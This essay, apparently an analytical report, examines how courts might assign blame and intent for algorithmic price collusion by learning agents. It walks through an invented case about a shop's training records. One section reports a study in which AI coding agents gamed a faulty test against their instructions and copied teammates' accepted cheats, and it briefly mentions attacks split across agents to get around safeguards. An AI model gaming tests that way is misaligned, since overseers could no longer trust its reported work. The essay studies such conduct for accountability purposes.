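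The cost discount causes trouble when we apply the formula to prices. Either of two grim-trigger sellers could end the high prices on its own by undercutting the other, but at a discount factor of 0.9 it would lose 15 in profit. If N is 60, its individual blame is (60 − 15) / 60 = 0.75. At a discount factor of 0.95 it would lose 35, and its blame falls to 0.42. A seller therefore gets less blame under the formula when it gains more from high prices. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of costs partly to the modeller, and a court should refuse to count lost profits from the conduct it is judging.

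*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov 2018) adds that a group is to blame only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. The philosopher David Cooper, whom Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, doubts that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. He compares it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes hackers who split an attack among several AI agents to get around safeguards, and warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming tasks in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could submit honest code or report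 the problem, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

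Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work had an accepted label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker causal evidence than the team experiments, because agents with cheating neighbours could have differed in other ways, such as how many rounds they had worked. When the networks moved to a second problem, no agent cheated.

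Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the results don't apply to every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents were also writing code, so the study doesn't show that price-fixing would spread the same way.

One of Vaid's experiments provides the numbers needed to divide blame. Agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, but the cheating was not labeled. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 of 80 did. Suppose two honest teammates could have posted warnings with almost no effort but stayed silent. The next agent's chance of cheating was then 61/80, and they could have reduced it to 2/80. Their group blame is the difference, 59/80, or about 0.74.

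The first warning lowers the chance by 49/80 and the second by 10/80. Each teammate would be first in one order and second in the other, so each one's share of the blame is the average, about 0.37. If we instead judged each teammate by how much a warning would have lowered the chance while the other stayed silent, each share would be 0.61, and the two would add up to more than the group's blame.

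By Naumov's standard, the teammates would also have to know how to stop the cheating, which was hard. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label. An honest agent that waited until the cheat had passed the automatic check would have had little chance of stopping it.

The system's designers could have done more to prevent the cheating, and more easily. Vaid traced much of the earliest cheating to a sentence in the instructions that told agents code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The first group worked alone and the second in teams, so the sentence may not explain the whole difference. Dividing the blame only among the agents leaves out whoever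 wrote the sentence.

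## What a training history can prove

A court needs the agent's training history to find out who wrote an instruction or chose a setting, and what they knew at the time. None of the pricing lawsuits described earlier has depended on such a record, so the case below is invented.

Two online shops, A and B, sell similar products and change their prices once a minute. The market is the one from the 2020 Q-learning experiment, where the competitive price is about 1.47. Each shop has its own Q-learning agent, and the two have never been in contact. Shop A trained its agent in a simulator against a copy of itself, launched it on 1 January and let it keep learning. By mid-April both shops were charging about 1.78, and have done so for a year. A customer sues, and the court obtains A's full record but only the public prices from B.

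| Evidence | What the court has |
|---|---|
| Objective | Shop A's own profit |
| Discount factor | 0.95, raised from 0.5 during development |
| Inputs | Both shops' last prices |
| Simulations | 40 training runs; the team's report lists each run's average price and profit |
| Version launched | Run 31, the most profitable; notes on several rejected runs say "price wars" |
| Saved runs | The court's expert finds that 8 of the 40 learned to punish price cuts, and that those 8 earned the most |
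| Weekly versions | The launch version punishes price cuts, the February versions do not, and every version from 3 March onwards does |
| Live prices | Close to competitive until about 10 March, then climbing until mid-April |
| New runs with the same code | 41 of 200 learn to punish price cuts |
| Retraining against a rival stuck at 1.78 | The agent cuts its price to 1.62 |

### Settings and inputs

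The objective proves little, since any firm wants profit. The discount factor has a large effect on prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* reports 1,800 training runs in a version of the 2020 market. The average profit gain was 0.23 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.65 at a discount factor of 0.95. All 500 runs at 0.95 ended above competitive profits, and the lowest profit gain was 0.13.

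Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.95 probably made high prices much more likely, but it also had an obvious business reason. At 0.5, profit two minutes away counts for only a quarter as much as profit now, which makes no sense for a shop. Even at 0.95, profit an hour away counts for less than 5%. The change shows that the agent was patient enough for a threat to work. It would be evidence of purpose only alongside something like a note from the engineer who made it, saying that it would stop the agents undercutting each other.

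Such settings may matter less with other learning methods. Friedrich and colleagues trained neural-network agents to sell a limited stock before a deadline, as airlines do with seats. The agents learned to collude under a range of settings, unless the researchers deliberately made the learning targets unstable.

A's agent could see B's last price, so it could have learned to punish B. If A had left that price out of the agent's inputs, its lawyers would argue that the agent couldn't have colluded. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) weakens this defence. Courthoud let each of two Q-learning agents see only its own last price, in a market with five possible prices and very similar products. Over 100 simulations, prices and profits still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

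When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, the other kept its price unchanged because it couldn't see the cut. The first agent then lowered its own price further for a few periods, lost money and went back up, so in effect it had learned to punish itself. Late in training an agent rarely explores, so after trying a cut once it goes back to following its table, which sets an even lower price after a low one. This makes the cut look unprofitable. To discover that repeating the same cut would be profitable, the agent would have to explore twice in a row. If it explores in 1% of periods, that happens about once in 10,000 periods.

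Courthoud thinks this behaviour meets Harrington's definition of collusion but accepts that this is debatable. The behaviour is hard to see as a threat, since B could undercut such an agent forever without any response. Evidence that A's agent did not use B's prices would therefore rebut the claim that it was threatening B, but the high price could still be an accident of learning.

### What the team saw before launch

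The team's report gave average prices of about 1.78 for the best runs. That is 21% above the competitive price, which anyone with the simulator's demand formula could have calculated. The report didn't mention punishment, which the court's expert found only later by testing the saved runs. The team therefore knew that its agent charged high prices against a copy of itself, but not why.

This did not mean the agent would do the same against B, because Q-learning agents trained apart usually fail to collude when they first meet. An engineer who knew this could honestly have expected the simulated prices to collapse in the real market, as they did for the first ten weeks. But the engineer might also have known that such pairs can recover once they resume learning.

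The simulation report alone therefore supports recklessness at most, since nobody could be practically certain that live prices would be high. A report from May would be stronger evidence, because by then its readers could see what the agent was doing to live prices.

### Keeping the most profitable run

People chose to launch run 31, even though it arose by chance. If a fifth of all runs learn to punish and those runs always earn the most, a team that launches a run at random gets a punishing agent 20% of the time. A team that trains ten and launches the most profitable gets one 89% of the time, and with 40 runs it is almost certain to. This can happen even if nobody on the team knows what a reward-punishment scheme is. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider argues more generally that people control every step of building an AI system, including data selection, training, testing and tuning.

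Whether choosing run 31 shows intent depends on why the team chose it, and the saved program would be identical whatever the reason. Under the formal definitions, people can intend only what they believe they can affect. If a script picked the run with the highest profit and nobody looked further, the team did not intend to hold up B's price, though it may have been negligent. If an engineer studied the price charts, saw that run 31 followed every price cut with a deeper one, and kept it for that reason, the choice would be evidence of purpose.

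The note "price wars" on the rejected runs is ambiguous. The engineer may have wanted to avoid erratic prices, which annoy customers, or may have wanted an agent that wouldn't compete. The court can check how the team treated runs that settled at a steady 1.50. If the team rejected those too, it wasn't choosing for stability. If it shortlisted them and rejected only the erratic runs, the innocent explanation becomes more likely.

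Rejected runs can also help the defence. If the team had noticed the punishments, discarded all eight of those runs and launched the agent from the ninth most profitable run, that would be good evidence that the team was trying to avoid collusion, even if the agent later learned to punish B.

How the team scored its runs also matters. Scoring an agent against a copy of itself rewards any rule that keeps both prices high. Scoring it against several unfamiliar rivals would have removed most of that reward and given a better forecast of live profits. Using a copy is simpler, so the choice proves little by itself. It would mean more if an engineer had suggested testing against unfamiliar rivals and a manager had refused because that test favoured agents that set lower prices.

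However, run 31 changed after launch. By February it no longer punished price cuts, so it seems to have lost much of what it had learned in the simulator. The team's choice is therefore better evidence of what the team wanted than of what caused the prices customers paid a year later.

### Dating the punishment

To find when A's agent learned to punish price cuts, the expert loads each weekly version of it, enters 1.78 as A's last price and 1.62 as B's, and records what the agent charges next. This doesn't require B's agent. The expert should also test a price rise by B, because many Q-learning sellers lower their prices after any unfamiliar move.

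In A's record, the punishment returns on 3 March and prices start to climb a week later. That order fits the theory that a threat made the high prices possible. If the punishment had returned only in June, something else would have raised prices in the spring. For example, the agents might have stopped trying price cuts before learning what undercutting would earn.

The dates also matter for judging the team. The launch version already punished price cuts, so a simple test in December would have revealed this behaviour. If the behaviour had first appeared in March, no test of the launch version could have found it, and the team's fault would depend on how closely it monitored the agent after launch.

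*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* proposes a more thorough method. An investigator checks what both agents would charge after every possible pair of prices and draws an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow. With three prices there are nine pairs. In one competitive example, all nine arrows lead straight to the pair where both prices are low. In a fully collusive example, seven pairs lead to that low-price pair, which then leads back to the high prices. This pattern is a sign of punishment followed by forgiveness. With 15 prices, the agents that earned the most typically had one pair that nearly all the others passed through on the way back to high prices.

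The method needs no information about costs or customers, but the paper presents it as a screen, not as proof of collusion. An agent may respond arbitrarily to prices it has rarely seen, and the arrows can't show an agreement, intent or harm. The method misses grim trigger, because prices never return to the high level after a punishment. It also requires both agents, so in this case the court could draw only A's half of each arrow.

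### Running the training again

Because A trained its agent against a copy, the expert can repeat the simulator stage with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the program's random choices. The agent learned to punish price cuts in 41 of 200 new runs (about 20%). Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 15% and 26%, so the result of run 31 was neither rare nor inevitable. A team that trained 40 agents should have expected about eight to behave this way, but a team that trained one would probably have missed the problem.

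If the true rate had been one in 200, a team with 40 runs would have had only an 18% chance of finding even one punishing agent. That would make it easier to believe the outcome was an accident. But the expert needs many runs to show that punishing agents are rare. If none of 20 new runs produced one, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

The expert can also change one setting at a time. If the agents learned to punish in hardly any runs with a discount factor of 0.5, raising it to 0.95 was an important cause of the punishment. That result wouldn't explain why the team raised it.

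A simpler test is to retrain the agent against a rival whose price is fixed at 1.78. A's agent learned to charge 1.62, close to the most profitable reply. This rebuts the claim that a bug or a hidden price floor had kept it at 1.78. It doesn't show that the threat of B's response had kept the price up, because an agent that had merely got stuck at 1.78 could also learn to undercut when retrained.

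Courthoud proposes a more informative version, in which the rival keeps following the rule it has learned. Courthoud froze one agent, restarted exploration in the other and let that one learn again. The retrained agent learned to earn more, whether the agents saw only their own last prices or both prices. When the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining didn't improve profits. Courthoud therefore treats a gain from retraining as a sign of collusion.

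That interpretation has a gap, because two patient agents using grim trigger would pass the test. Neither could find anything better than the high price. The court should therefore also check the price, because a high price that persists through long retraining is better evidence of a working threat than one that doesn't.

Courthoud considers retraining impractical in a live market because the firm would lose money while its agent explored, and every rival would have to stop learning during that time. Courthoud instead proposes using one firm's own records. For each situation and each price the agent has tried in it, the method takes the most recent profit and the situation that followed, then calculates the best pricing rule from those observations. In simulations, this rule was consistently more competitive than the one the agents had been using, but the gains in profit were noisy or not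 significant.

A court with A's logs but nothing from B could use this method, though it might have little data. Suppose an agent follows the 2020 experiment's exploration schedule and goes live after 1.5 million simulated periods. In its first year it would choose a random price only about 540 times, or roughly 36 times for each of the 15 prices.

### From the agent to the people

Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that when nobody can understand how an AI system makes decisions, proof of intent will often fail. He imagines a trading program made of neural networks, with a Twitter account and a single goal, profit. The program learns to retweet news articles and to place orders and quickly withdraw them. A share price crashes, the program makes money, and investors sue for market manipulation. The designer answers that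 the program's only goal was lawful and that its methods came as a surprise. If the law requires proof that the designer intended to move the price, the investors will probably lose.

Bathaee distinguishes weak black boxes, where experts can roughly rank which information mattered to the system, from strong ones, where they can't do even that, including by studying the outputs afterwards. A Q-table is neither, since anyone can look up what the agent would do. A pricing agent built from neural networks is harder to understand, but the expert in A's case didn't need to understand its inner workings. The expert only had to present a saved version with a price cut and record its response, and the team could have done the same. Bathaee's argument is much stronger if a firm ran no tests and saved no versions, or if its agent did something that no reasonable test would have covered.

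A criminal case about trading software shows what direct evidence of intent looks like. Michael Coscia used programs that placed large commodity orders to move prices and then cancelled the orders, a practice known as spoofing. A jury convicted him on all counts in 2015, and *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) upheld the conviction. The programs' designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017).

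The code supported that testimony. It cancelled the large orders after a certain time, once the small orders had gone through, or as soon as anyone filled a large one. Perkins Coie, another law firm, quotes the court's view that these rules together "clearly indicate an intent to cancel". The trading record did too, as only 0.08% of Coscia's large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange went through.

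Coscia's designer wrote the cancellation rules because Coscia asked for them. Nobody wrote run 31's response to a price cut, so its table can't reveal anyone's purpose in the same way. The closest equivalent would be an instruction to launch an agent that punishes price cuts, together with testimony from the engineer who received it.

Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" framework offers a way to organise less direct evidence, using three features of an AI system to judge the people behind it. The system's goals are evidence of what they intended, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were. A court would then draw a diagram linking the people, companies and AI systems involved, and decide how much each link contributed to the harm.

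Mukherjee and Chang use RealPage as their example of an algorithmic cartel. They weigh the link between the company and its software heavily because they read the government's complaint as describing a goal of coordination, predictions based on competitors' private data, and advisers who reinforced the software's rents instead of guarding against collusion. These are allegations, and the court ruling they cite in support decided only that a lawsuit could proceed. RealPage also fits their framework unusually well, because one company designed the software and collected everyone's data.

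The framework gives a weaker result for shop A. A goal of profit is little evidence of intent. The simulation report supports constructive knowledge, which means the law treats A as knowing what it should have known. A also had no safeguard against the punishment of price cuts and apparently never tested for it. These facts make a good case for negligence and perhaps for recklessness, but a criminal price-fixing conviction requires more than either, and neither amounts to an agreement with B.

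Mukherjee and Chang would excuse a developer if reasonable inquiry could not have revealed the danger and the system's own predictions did not include it. Shop A would struggle to use this defence, because the version it launched already punished price cuts.

### What is missing from A's record

A's agent learned from B's responses, so B's agent produced half of its training history. A's logs contain the prices B charged, but not what B's agent would have charged in situations that never arose. In a year at 1.78, most of the situations that matter, such as a long series of price cuts by A, never arose. The expert could build an imitation of B's agent from its past prices, but the imitation's response to such a series would be a guess.

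If the court later obtained B's record and found similar settings, they could reflect the separate but aligned training that Friedrich and colleagues describe, or two teams following the same published tutorial. To tell which, the court would need evidence of contact between the shops, or of an adviser who worked for both.

Nobody can rerun the spring when prices rose, with the same customers, costs and competitors. New training runs depend on A's simulator. If it overstates or understates how readily customers switch shops, agents trained in it may collude more or less often than agents in the real market would.

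Sometimes several explanations fit everything in the record. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes sellers that coordinate profitably even though each one's prices, viewed individually, match those of a competitive seller. Tests for high prices can't detect this coordination, and audits based on regret don't reliably distinguish it from competition. The only sign is how the sellers' prices move together, but sellers that lawfully share infrastructure can produce the same pattern. The paper concludes that investigators should instead ask how many independent decision-makers a market has. A seller's record could show that it shared a supplier with a competitor without showing whether it chose the supplier for that reason.

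### Tracing what a language model learned

A shop that uses a language model has no record of how the model learned about price wars. Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output. Ideally, it would predict how leaving out a document would have changed the output, but researchers can't yet do this reliably.

Even perfect attribution of an agent's behavior to its training data would have limited value in court. Suppose it traced the origin of an agent's offer to fix prices to an economics textbook and a news report about a cartel. The developer probably collected both along with billions of other pages. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer who trains a system on data reflecting a known risk can't later claim ignorance of that risk. That argument is too broad for general-purpose language models, because their training data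 describe almost every known way of breaking the law.

Fine-tuning data could be much better evidence, since someone usually chooses it for a particular job. If a vendor fine-tunes a pricing assistant on 5,000 past decisions, and includes only decisions after which rivals raised their prices, it is doing what the team did with run 31, except that it selects examples instead of finished agents. An expert could measure the effect without attribution by fine-tuning the same model on randomly chosen decisions and comparing the prices.

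### Who has to keep these records?

The case against shop A depends on the shop having saved 40 runs and a version for every week. In US federal courts, firms must preserve relevant records once they expect a lawsuit. If a firm destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the firm. But a team usually discards its failed training runs long before anyone expects a lawsuit.

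The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk. In the text adopted in 2024, the only pricing uses on the high-risk list are in life and health insurance, so the rule would not cover an ordinary shop's pricing agent.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, discusses proposals for broader duties. Firms might have to disclose documentation of their models, training data and algorithms, or authorities might gain a right to audit them after the fact. The OECD also recommends asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did. Test reports and discarded versions of the algorithm would then be central evidence.

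Storage space is a poor excuse for keeping no training records, at least with Q-learning. A table with 3,375 entries takes up about 27 kilobytes, so a year of weekly versions would fit in an email attachment. Saved versions of a large neural network need far more space, but a firm could still keep the settings, random seeds, test results and reasons for rejecting each run.

Firms have a stronger reason to keep few records. A team that tests its agent and saves the results creates evidence of what it knew. If it never runs the tests, it can be accused only of carelessness. If courts punished firms only for what they knew, a cautious lawyer might advise a firm to run fewer tests and delete more of its records.

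Both legal proposals would reduce that incentive. Mukherjee and Chang would let a firm use records of careful design and testing in its defence. Bathaee would go further. If a firm lets an opaque agent act on its own and the law asks for a justification, the firm would have to prove that the agent's conduct was justified. Under that rule, a shop that had deleted its 39 rejected runs would struggle to show that it chose run 31 for an innocent reason.
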